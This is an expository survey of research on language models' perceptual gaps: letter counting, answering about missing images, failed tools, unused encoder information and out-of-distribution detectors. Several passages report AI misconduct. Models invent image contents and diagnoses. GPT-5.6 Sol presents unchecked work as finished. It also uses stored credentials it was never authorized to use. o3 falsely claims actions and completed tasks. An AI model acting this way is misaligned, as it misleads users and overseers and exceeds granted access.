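Language models can keep most of their performance when text is split in unusual places, which suggests that they don't depend heavily on the usual tokens. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge and reasoning. With random splits, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73%. With text split into single letters, they kept 91%, 79% and 62%. Models have evidently learned enough about the pieces to recognize a word even when that combination of pieces was rare or absent in training.

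Splitting text differently helped with some other tasks too. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of long numbers in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. Grouping from the right, as people do with commas, raised Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

This robustness is weaker outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages. Random splits reduced the average performance of Llama 3.1 8B by 24%, Qwen3-8B by 11% and Gemma 3 12B by 10%. Performance fell more in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many small pieces. Fine-tuning on varied splits made the models more robust, and training on English alone also helped in the other languages.

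Zheng and colleagues also found that models that had only gone through the first stage of training treated unusually split text as if it contained misspellings. Their replies imitated the supposed errors until they became nonsense. Instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, taught them to reply normally. A model can therefore detect that text has been split in an unusual way, but when a user asks about "strawberry", the word is split in the usual way.

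### Step-by-step reasoning and newer models

A model that writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y" before answering turns the hidden letters into separate tokens that it can go through one at a time. CharBench ruled this out by requiring models to answer with only a number, so its scores measure what they can do in a single step. Zhao and colleagues found that prompting o1-mini to think step by step raised its average score across their tasks from 25% to 37%, but the same prompt made almost no difference to a weaker model, Doubao-lite. Models can also call a program to count the letters, if they decide they need one.

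Larni and colleagues tested more recent open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best of them can now count the characters in a single word almost perfectly. After four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B got 98% without reasoning and 100% with it. Larger models also did better. Without reasoning, accuracy rose from 70% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 96% for the largest. Datta and colleagues had found no benefit from size, but they tested older models with at most 9 billion parameters, and their tests were on letters instead of length.

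Reasoning doesn't always help. When Qwen3.6-27B had to recognize palindromes, words that read the same backwards, reasoning raised its accuracy from 92% to 96% if the prompt contained no examples. With four examples, reasoning lowered accuracy from 95% to 89%, mainly because the model rejected more real palindromes. For Gemma 4 31B, reasoning made almost no difference on the easier tasks.

Every model did poorly when asked to copy out the text between two character positions, such as 812 and 830, in a document of 200 to 500 words. With four examples, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored highest at 6.75%, and most of the others scored at or near zero. The task requires an exact count over thousands of characters, while an approximate count is enough for line breaks.

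These results do not cover the leading commercial systems. Rabe and colleagues observed in early 2026 that many models had improved on the famous strawberry question, but that recent ones still made mistakes on small variations of it. A model may have learned the answer to the famous version, so asking about "strawberry" is no longer a good test of whether it can count letters.

### No sign of trouble in the question

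"How many r's are in strawberry?" is an ordinary English sentence about an ordinary word. Every token in it is common, so a detector that flags unusual inputs has no reason to react. The word itself gives little warning either. The models in CharBench mostly miscounted different words from one another, which suggests that there is no small set of treacherous words that a model could learn to avoid. (Long words and frequently repeated letters do carry a higher risk.)

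Research on other kinds of question gives mixed results on whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions, models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. For one group of wrong answers, models gave confidence close to zero when the answer came from a user, but up to 60% when it was their own. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence rose with accuracy overall, particularly in reasoning models, but changed too little with the difficulty of the question. On the easiest questions in one set, models reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time.

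Neither paper tested letter questions, and there is a specific reason to doubt a model's confidence on them. In the wrong answers Datta and colleagues examined, the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B raised the probability of its habitual answer, 1, by about 30% on average. A high probability in such a case is due to the model's habit rather than the letters in the word.

The same experiments suggest that a better sign of error would be disagreement between the count a probe reads inside the model and the count the model gives. But the probe would have to be very accurate. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 letter-counting questions correctly, and the probe is right 80% of the time whether or not the model is. The probe would disagree with at least 8 of the 10 wrong answers, but also with 18 of the 90 right ones, so about two thirds of the disagreements would be false alarms.

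## Answering about images and files that never arrived

An image that never arrived should be the easiest missing input for a model to notice, because the prompt contains no image tokens, but ordinary training doesn't teach models to check for them. Researchers at Stanford and at OpenAI have measured how often models answer questions about missing images anyway.

### The Phantom-0 test

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about pictures that were never supplied. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, birds, circuit diagrams, number plates and paintings. The researchers sent the questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the companies' APIs, with no other instructions. If a question could also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on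 the image."

GPT-5 then judged the responses and counted one as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor showed any uncertainty. The average mirage rate was above 60%, and newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because a refusal to give medical advice would also count as a mirage if it didn't mention the image.

Many of the answers were very specific. GPT-5 wrote a chest X-ray report under the usual headings and found no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro said a newspaper was in Spanish, but on a lower thinking setting it said Chinese. Each answer is plausible by itself and is worded just like a description of a real picture.

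Phantom-0 is fairly good evidence that models fail to notice that an image is missing, because they could have said so. It can't rule out that a model noticed and answered as if the image were there, but in both cases the user gets no warning.

### How the prompt affects the rate

The rate rose when the researchers added a type of instruction common in evaluations, describing the model as a vision-language assistant and telling it to base its statements on the visual evidence. Most models then produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Developers use such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is a picture, but they wrongly imply that a picture is present when none is.

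Putting "Number of attachments: 1" before each question also greatly raised the mirage rate. Without that line, the companies' chat apps reported a missing image more often than the same models did through the API. Asadi and colleagues infer that the apps have some safeguard, which they did not identify. With the line, the apps produced mirages about as often as the models did through the API.

This could easily happen by accident, since the line imitates information that software adds when a user attaches a picture. If the software adds that information and the upload then fails, the model receives a false statement that an image is present. The risk is greatest in automated systems that nobody is watching. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* points out that it is hard to verify in such systems whether the image arrived.

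### Invented diagnoses

To see what models invent, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image: a skin mole, a heart trace (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together clearly outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

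All of these prompts falsely stated that one image was attached, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the model can notice a missing image. It is better evidence of what the model substitutes for the image.

Asadi and colleagues call the result a bias towards disease. Part of it may be reasonable guessing, since people tend to photograph moles that worry them, and medical teaching material shows more disease than a typical clinic does. To show a bias beyond that, researchers would have to compare the invented diagnoses with the diagnoses of real patients who send in such pictures.

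GPT-5's invented all-clear could do more harm than an invented tumour, because the patient would have no reason to seek a second opinion.

### High benchmark scores without images

The study's best-known result concerns benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) took six widely used tests of image and video understanding, once normally and once with all the pictures removed. Asadi and colleagues divided the second accuracy by the first and called the ratio a mirage score:

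mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

The models averaged 70–80%. By benchmark, the averages ran from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones generally at the upper end.

These figures don't show that the models failed to notice the missing images, because even a model that noticed had little room to report it. On five of the benchmarks the instructions were "You MUST select exactly one answer", and on the sixth the model could reply with only a word or a very short phrase.

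Lucky guesses also raise the ratio. Suppose a model gets 70% of yes/no questions right with images and guesses at random without them, getting about 50% right. Its mirage score is 50/70, or 71%, though it learned nothing from the text.

Luck matters less when there are more options. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images with up to five options each, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 468 of 1,042 correctly without the images. That is 45%, compared with 63.5% with the images, which gives a mirage score of 71%. Random guessing among five options would get 20%. Subtracting that from both figures leaves 25 points out of 43.5, or 57%, so the text alone gave the model more than half of its advantage over random guessing.

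A model can guess the answer to a question about a missing image in several ways. Medical questions often describe the patient, and a doctor could also use that description to narrow down the answer. Other clues come from flaws in the test. Some wrong options are implausible, language models that helped write the questions left patterns in them, and some test questions have ended up in training data. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about those tests.

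Such clues are hard to remove. MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects, was filtered to exclude questions that text-only models could solve. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 858 of the test's 1,730 questions correctly without the images, or about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

The paper states that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. But this conflicts with its own counts, in which Gemini 3 Pro got 335 MicroVQA questions right without images (32%) and 68.8% right with them, a gain of 37 points. The most likely explanation seems to be that the paper accidentally swapped the counts for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, since switching them back would make the counts agree with the claim.

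### What remains after removing the leaks

Asadi and colleagues also tried to clean three of the benchmarks by removing every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. This eliminated 74–77% of each test. When the models were scored on the remaining questions with images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA.

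A score of 15.4% is worse than guessing among five options, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 is nearly blind to microscope images. The cleaning method itself lowers the score. If three models guessed independently at random among five options, at least one of them would be right on

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the questions. The method would therefore discard about half of a perfectly sound test. On every question that survives, all three models' guesses from the text were wrong, so a model that still relies partly on the text will do worse than chance. The researchers warn that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing these models with one another. The order of the models did change on two of the three benchmarks, so the leaks may also distort rankings.

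### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The clearest demonstration of questions leaking their answers used ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small language model that can't accept images, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers with the X-rays left out. On a private part of the test, it scored higher than all the leading multimodal models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Its explanations of what the X-rays showed were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

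This model could not have noticed a missing image, because it had no way to receive one. Its success shows that a model can do well on the test without seeing the images. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, since the model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably had not studied them. Doctors who had worked through that many past questions might have learned the patterns too.

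If a model can write a convincing description of an X-ray it never received, a user can't tell from the description whether the image arrived. A longer or more detailed description is no better as evidence.

### Telling the model to guess

Only one of the benchmark experiments bears on whether a model is aware that an image is missing. GPT-5.1 answered questions from three benchmarks without their images, first with no comment and then with a statement that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. The model had the same useful information both times, but its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when it was told the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

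If GPT-5.1 had already taken the missing image into account, being told about it should have changed little. The drop therefore suggests that the model was not treating the image as missing until it was told. Asadi and colleagues go further and propose that the model has two modes. It either behaves as if it had an image and picks up subtle patterns in the question, or reasons cautiously from the obvious clues.

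However, besides stating that the image was missing, the added text asked for a guess and a written reason, and either request could change how the model chooses an answer. A better comparison would ask for a guess and a reason in both conditions and vary only the statement about the image. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine the model's internals, so the two modes remain a hypothesis.

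Test makers commonly look for questions that don't need their images by asking a model to guess the answers without them. Because of the drop, this check will miss questions that the same model would get right if nobody mentioned the missing image.

### OpenAI's test with missing charts

OpenAI ran a similar test on its own models and published the results in system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. The test uses CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, with all the images removed. OpenAI lists the results under deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. But the test measures whether the model attempts an answer, so it also counts answers from models that didn't notice the images were missing.

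The first results are from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the next are from its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied GPT-5.2. Both cards also report a test in which the model needs to browse the web but its browsing tool is broken. All figures are for the reasoning versions of the models, and lower figures are better.

| Model | Missing image | Broken browsing tool |
|---|---|---|
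| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% (strict format), 34.1% (lenient) | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% (strict format), 54% (lenient) | 9.1% |

The big improvement from o3 to GPT-5 followed training aimed at this problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In some of these tasks, the developers had removed important content from the request, as when a user asks about an image that isn't available, so GPT-5 was trained on situations much like the test.

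The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader collection of unanswerable questions. The share that the model correctly declined to answer rose from 44% to 53%. We would expect this if the training mostly taught GPT-5 to handle the particular situations it had practised, although the two models also differ in other ways.

GPT-5's 9% seems hard to reconcile with the high rates on Phantom-0, where GPT-5 was also tested. A low rate on missing charts evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on missing X-rays. The two tests use different questions and judging methods, and Asadi and colleagues also ran some models with little or no reasoning.

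The gain did not last in GPT-5.1, which attempted an answer about a third of the time, up from 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI may have changed the prompts between the two system cards, so the rise is uncertain. But a general change in how OpenAI measures deception is an unlikely cause, because the results barely changed for broken browsing tools and for impossible coding tasks (17% for GPT-5 and 17.6% for GPT-5.1).

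GPT-5.2 was far worse. OpenAI attributes this partly to prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys such a prompt cannot report a missing chart, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the format. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, an instruction to answer directly also led to more mirages.

Strict formats explain roughly two thirds of the increase from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The rate rose by 54.5 percentage points with strict formats and by 20 with lenient ones. But strict formats don't force a model to answer, since GPT-5.1 did equally well with both.

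The lenient figure better shows how often GPT-5.2 fails to notice or mention a missing image when it is free to mention it. The strict figure is more relevant to automated systems. A program that extracts numbers from charts will usually require a bare number, and at the strict rate of 88.8%, it would usually get one even if the chart had never arrived.

The same card reports that deception in ordinary ChatGPT use fell from 7.7% of responses with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. Missing images are presumably rare in ordinary use, so the overall rate can fall while this failure gets much worse.

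### Later system cards

The alignment results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in 2026, do not include this test. The GPT-5.2 figures are a year old and do not show how current models behave.

The cards in between contain only indirect evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in medical conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for additional context much less often than GPT-5.2, and one of its main weaknesses was failing to ask when information might be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some rates of deceptive behaviour on typical ChatGPT prompts were higher and others were lower.

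OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts about 30% fewer cases of GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresenting what work it had completed, based on new replies the model wrote to past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI excluded conversations with images or other media, so the forecast is little evidence of how the model responds when a picture is missing.

### Links, files and tools that fail

Web pages and files can also fail to arrive, and the model then often receives an error message. In OpenAI's browsing test, every call to the tool returned an error as text in the model's input, but o3 still gave a deceptive answer 61% of the time.

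Error messages seem to help newer models. GPT-5.2 had a failure rate of 9.1% with the broken browsing tool but 54% with missing images, even with lenient formats. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. But a gap of this kind makes sense, since a model only has to read an error message, whereas to detect a missing image it has to notice that something isn't there. If software reported every failed upload to the model in words, detecting a missing image would be more like reading an error message.

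Later models are better still at admitting that a tool failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model needs to search but has no working search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the lack of a working tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, with both at their highest reasoning setting. In an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Sol. For the smaller Luna models, the ratio was nearly 3. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent this behaviour.

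A model can also notice a failure and not report it. OpenAI examined the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks with unreliable tools or impossible coding problems, focusing on cases that an automated monitor had missed. The model recognized that its tools were unavailable, and it often treated the failure as temporary, looked for a workaround, or even planned to disclose it. Its final answer could still present unchecked work as finished. So an answer that doesn't mention a failure doesn't prove that the model was unaware of it.

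A model that notices it cannot read a file can cause a different problem by taking unauthorized steps to get access. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a job that GPT-5.6 Sol was running could not read its files in the cloud. The model searched hidden folders for stored login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorized it to use those credentials.

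Audio can go missing like images, for example when a chat app accepts a recording that the selected model can't process. The tests described here removed only images and tools, so they don't show whether models invent the contents of recordings as readily as those of images.

### Reasoning that is no longer there

A model's own earlier work can be missing too. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and some services delete those steps before the user's next message. If the user then asks "How did you get that?", the model no longer has the text the question is about. In 2025 the research organization Transluce described o3 explaining reasoning that was no longer in its context. OpenAI acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported finishing tasks that it hadn't, and invented past experiences.

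Deleted reasoning is harder for a model to detect than a missing picture, because the earlier question and answer are still there and the conversation looks complete. If the service deletes the reasoning every time, its absence is normal, so a detector of unusual inputs would not flag it. The model would need to know in general that its earlier reasoning is unavailable, and to tell the user that any explanation it gives now is a reconstruction.

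## Detail lost or left unused in image and video encoders

A user can't tell from a wrong answer about a picture whether shrinking and encoding the image destroyed the relevant detail or the language model failed to use it. Researchers can often find out by checking whether the encoder's vectors still contain the detail. They have found that many apparent failures of vision are failures to use information the model already has.

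### How small print disappears

Suppose a photo of a medicine label measures 2,016 × 2,016 pixels. The dose is 1.5 mg, in digits 30 pixels tall with a decimal point 4 pixels wide. The image encoder is a version of OpenAI's CLIP that takes pictures of 336 × 336 pixels. The LLaVA family of open models uses this version, according to *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026). The software therefore shrinks the photo sixfold in each dimension, and each new pixel is the average of a 6 × 6 block of old ones. The digits end up 5 pixels tall, which is barely legible, and the decimal point is only two thirds of a pixel wide.

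Whether the point remains visible depends on where it falls. On the usual brightness scale, 0 is black and 255 is white. If the point lies entirely inside one block of 36 pixels, it fills 16 of them, and the new pixel has a brightness of

255 × 20/36 ≈ 142,

which is a clear grey dot. If the point sits on the corner where four blocks meet, it covers only 4 pixels of each, and the four new pixels have a brightness of

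255 × 32/36 ≈ 227.

Paper texture or file compression can easily cause differences of that size. Moving the camera slightly could therefore make a model read "1.5" as "15", even though the digits stay equally clear. Newer systems accept larger images, but they have the same problem with smaller print.

CLIP then cuts the picture into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Each patch consists of 588 numbers (196 pixels in three colours), and the encoder turns it into a vector of 1,024 numbers. This step could in principle keep everything, though in a form that is hard to read out. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tested how well simple probes could read various visual cues at each stage. Right after the patches became vectors, the probes were only 13–32% accurate. They did much better on most cues in the encoder's late layers or the language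 model's early ones. Processing can't add information about the image, so the patch vectors must already have contained those cues.

In video, anything that happens between the sampled frames is also lost. Most video models extract features from each frame and then combine them over time, which works well when single frames show what is going on.

### Image pairs that CLIP encodes almost alike

OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions. Captions usually name the main objects but rarely mention which way a dog is facing, so this training does little to preserve such details.

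In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues searched for pairs of images that look clearly different to people but that CLIP encodes almost alike. They compared encodings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A pair qualified if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They wrote questions about 150 such pairs and counted a pair as correct only if the answers for both images were right. People got about 96% of the pairs right. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, got about 39%, and random guessing would get 25%. Each question had two options and no way to decline, so the scores don't measure the models' uncertainty.

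These pairs are not collisions. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are still

√(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

apart, compared with 1.41 for two vectors at right angles. The similarity also describes CLIP's single summary of the whole image, while a model like LLaVA receives the separate patch vectors, which may differ more.

Later work suggests that CLIP is less of a bottleneck than the original result implied. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, by Takishita, Gala and colleagues, studied three models built on CLIP and found that CLIP's vectors contain information the language model can read without further processing. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* took half of its test images from the CLIP-blind pairs and trained probes to tell altered images from the originals. A linear probe did almost as well as a more flexible one, which suggests that whatever signal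 the encoder kept was easy to read.

### Shapes that exist only in motion

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces 451 videos in which every frame looks like random noise. In most of them, the speckles inside a hidden word or shape drift one way while those around it drift the other. People group the speckles that move together, so the shape appears as soon as the video plays and vanishes when it stops. Six participants identified what was hidden in 98% of the videos, while all 29 models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%.

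Frame sampling explains only part of the models' failure. People's accuracy fell from 96% at 30 frames per second to 59% at 10 and 0% at 1, so people can't see the shape either when too many frames are removed. But the four models tested at different frame rates scored 0% even at 30.

The frames contain the answer. The researchers used optical flow, which estimates movement between frames, to find the edges of the moving regions and drew them onto the frames. GPT-4o's accuracy then rose from 0% to 59%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose to 52%.

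Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture makes them unable to extract motion. They trained two models on 400 of the videos, and neither got any test videos right. But 400 examples is a small number for learning a new kind of perception, so training on more might succeed. Resizing could also contribute to the failure, because the speckles are only one to three pixels wide and shrinking the video to a third of its size would blur most of them into grey.

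The prompts asked for one to five words, so a model could have answered "only noise". Instead, the Qwen models kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup", whatever the video showed.

A newer test has similar results. In *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid words, rotating objects and human movements in drifting dots and offered six options for each. People got 99.6% right. Ten models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 14–17% when they worked through a browser, which is about chance (16.7%). The browser gave them screenshots, and a single screenshot contains no motion. Giving the models 10 frames per second directly was a better test of their perception, but they still got only 17–21%. When the researchers removed the moving background, accuracy rose to 62–70%, and nearly every model read every word correctly.

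The models couldn't decline to choose an option. In one case the paper describes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the picture noisy and scattered but then chose "car" when the object was a planter. Seven of the ten models scored exactly 13.5% on the hidden words in the browser, which may mean each kept choosing the same option.

Models can use temporal information in some videos. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 64% of questions about ordinary videos correctly, but only 31% when the same frames were shuffled, so it evidently used the order of the frames when each frame showed recognizable things.

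But video-language models also fail to recognize some everyday motion. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested whether eight models could identify how a camera was moving. They got 14–24% right, against 98% for people and 17% for guessing. When asked about driving videos, the models often asserted that a car was staying in its lane when it was changing lanes. Cars usually stay in their lanes, so we would expect this answer from a model that falls back on the most common case without reporting any doubt.

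### Reading the encoder directly

A low score on a visual benchmark doesn't show where a detail went missing. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people can solve. The best model answered 65.6% of them correctly in at least one of three tries, but the paper warns that accuracy alone can't isolate the cause of an error.

An encoder-only readout can narrow it down. It skips the language model and tries to solve the task from the encoder's vectors. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, used this method on tasks such as matching points between two pictures. A model might have to say which of four marked points in one photo corresponds to a reference point in another. The readout works as follows:

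1. Run both pictures through the encoder.
2. Take the vectors at the reference point and at each of the four candidates.
3. Choose the candidate whose vector is most similar to the reference.

If the encoder's output alone gives the right answer and the full model does not, the encoder kept the detail and a later part of the model failed to use it. Fu and colleagues found that full models did much worse than their encoders and often scored close to chance.

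*Hidden in plain sight* reports that useful visual information remained accessible throughout the model and that tuning the prompt helped only a little. Retraining the language model improved accuracy more than retraining the encoder or the adapter, so the failure to use that information is at least partly due to a lack of training.

Other studies have found the same gap between what probes can recover from the encoder and what the full model gets right. In *Grid2Matrix* (2026), models had to copy out the colours of a grid. Qwen3-VL got 35% of the cells right on a 12 × 12 grid, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while a probe on its encoder was still highly accurate. That probe read the vectors before the step that compresses them for the language model, so the compression might have destroyed the detail. *Sophon* (2026) rules out that explanation for a different task, judging direction.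 Probes on the encoders were 83–85% accurate, while the full models were 35–55% accurate. Further probes could still tell left from right at the point where the model produces its answer.

Comparing probes with full models is somewhat unfair to the models, because researchers train the probe on the task but only prompt the model. Fu and colleagues' point-matching readout, however, needs no such training. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) masked the image to highlight the regions that the model's deeper layers already attended to, and accuracy rose in several model families without retraining. The models must therefore have had usable information but failed to draw on it.

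A failed readout is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cautions that its probes, which averaged the vectors of all the patches, may have missed information that was present. To prove that a detail is gone, researchers have to show that two different inputs produce the same vectors (a true collision).

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common the two failures are. When a model answered wrongly, they used probes to check whether it had encoded the relevant object and its colour, material or shape. They estimated that the evidence was encoded but unused in 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's, or at least 77.5% and 61% after allowing for mistakes by the probes.

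A simple example shows why the correction matters. Suppose a probe finds the right answer in 80 of 100 errors. If it always succeeds when the evidence is there and guesses right a quarter of the time when it isn't, the true share u satisfies

u + 0.25 × (1 − u) = 0.80,

so u is about 73%, not 80%.

These estimates cover simple properties of objects and can't be extended to tiny print. But they suggest that an error signal is often available, since the model's answer disagreed with its own visual evidence in most of these errors.

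### Doubt that does not stop the answer

Step-by-step reasoning gives a model a chance to notice missing information. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Look Light, Think Heavy* by covering critical parts of images with mosaics. They used GPT-4.1 to mark where a model questioned what it had seen or its own logic. Models expressed both kinds of doubt more often when the information was hidden, but they rarely declined to answer.

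The models had apparently detected a sign of the problem, but their doubt didn't determine the outcome. This may be partly because they questioned the image less and less as their reasoning went on, while doubts about their logic peaked halfway through. In the model whose internals the researchers examined most closely, attention also shifted from the image to the text it had already written. Reasoning step by step reduced accuracy at counting objects by 4.8% on average, though it raised accuracy in mathematics by 6.1%.

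Jin and colleagues give one example of a model that handled the problem well. OpenAI's o3 noticed the mosaic, zoomed in on it, found no usable detail and declined to answer. But o3 also tried to answer most of OpenAI's questions about missing charts, so one good example is not much evidence that it is reliable.

The kind of damage also matters. *Seeing without Looking* asked seven open models whether a particular object was in a picture and let them answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". When the picture was three quarters random noise, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "unknown" 81% of the time, Gemma 3 78%, Molmo 16% and the other four models at most 3%. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of those four, never answered "unknown", although its accuracy had fallen from 97% to 70%.

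When three quarters of the picture was black instead, no model chose "unknown" more than about 9% of the time. Most models often answered "no" about objects that the black area covered. That answer is defensible if the question is about what the picture now shows, but it would mislead a user who wants to know what was in the room. A large black area is at least as easy to detect as noise, so the models probably had a signal that something was wrong but didn't use it as a reason to answer "unknown".

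### Simple visual tasks in late 2026

The best current models have improved a lot, but vision is still their weak point on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are simple for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. Some concentration in visual errors is expected because 58% of the questions include a picture and the researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong. But on a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones, getting 84% right compared with 76% of the mathematical ones. The models did best on mathematics and worst on vision.

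More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Questions were grouped into families of four similar ones, and a family counted as solved only if the model got all four right on each of four tries. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Averaged over all 18 models, extra reasoning added 28.5 points on following constraints and 1.9 on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score was lower with more reasoning (47.9%, against 62.1% with less).

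We would expect this if the detail never reached the language model, because more thinking can't restore it. But it would also happen if the model misread the picture at the start and then reasoned from its own description. The benchmark doesn't separate these causes. Across all types of question, about half of the lost family score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right. A model that sometimes reads a picture correctly has probably received the detail, so at least some of the visual errors are likely to be failures to use it.

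The models gave a definite reply in all but 4% of their wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second AI judge found less hedging but the same order (26%, 10% and 6%).

Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures can't show whether hedging is a useful warning. If a model hedged on 39% of its right answers as well as 39% of its wrong ones, its hedging would not help a user tell them apart.

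## Out-of-distribution detectors and where they fail

One safeguard against perceptual gaps is a program that checks each input before the model answers. The best-studied version is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs that differ from the model's training data. If someone mislabels a file and a chest X-ray goes to a classifier for colon tissue, the detector should stop the image before the classifier names a tissue type.

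Out-of-distribution detectors work well when the input is plainly different from the training data and much less well when the difference is subtle. Many perceptual gaps don't make the input look different.

### What a detector computes

Most detectors leave the trained classifier as it is and compute a single number from its internals. An image classifier turns a picture x into a vector of features, z. It then multiplies z by a matrix of weights, W, to get one raw score per class, called a logit:

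ℓ = Wz.

The detector computes a score s(x) from the logits or the features and flags the picture if the score is below a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and *CORE* (2026) describe the most common scores. In the versions below, a higher score means a more normal picture.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability that the classifier gives to its top class:

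s(x) = max_c exp(ℓ_c) / Σ_k exp(ℓ_k).

The energy score adds up the same exponentials without dividing:

s(x) = log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k).

If a picture's logits for cat, dog and truck are 8, 2 and 1, its MSP is 99.7% and its energy score is 8.0. A second picture with logits of 2, −4 and −5 has the same differences between classes, so its MSP is also 99.7%, but its energy score is only 2.0. The energy score can therefore flag a picture that matches no class well, even when it matches one class much better than the others.

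Mahalanobis distance uses the features. The detector first calculates the average feature vector μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how the features normally vary. Then

s(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

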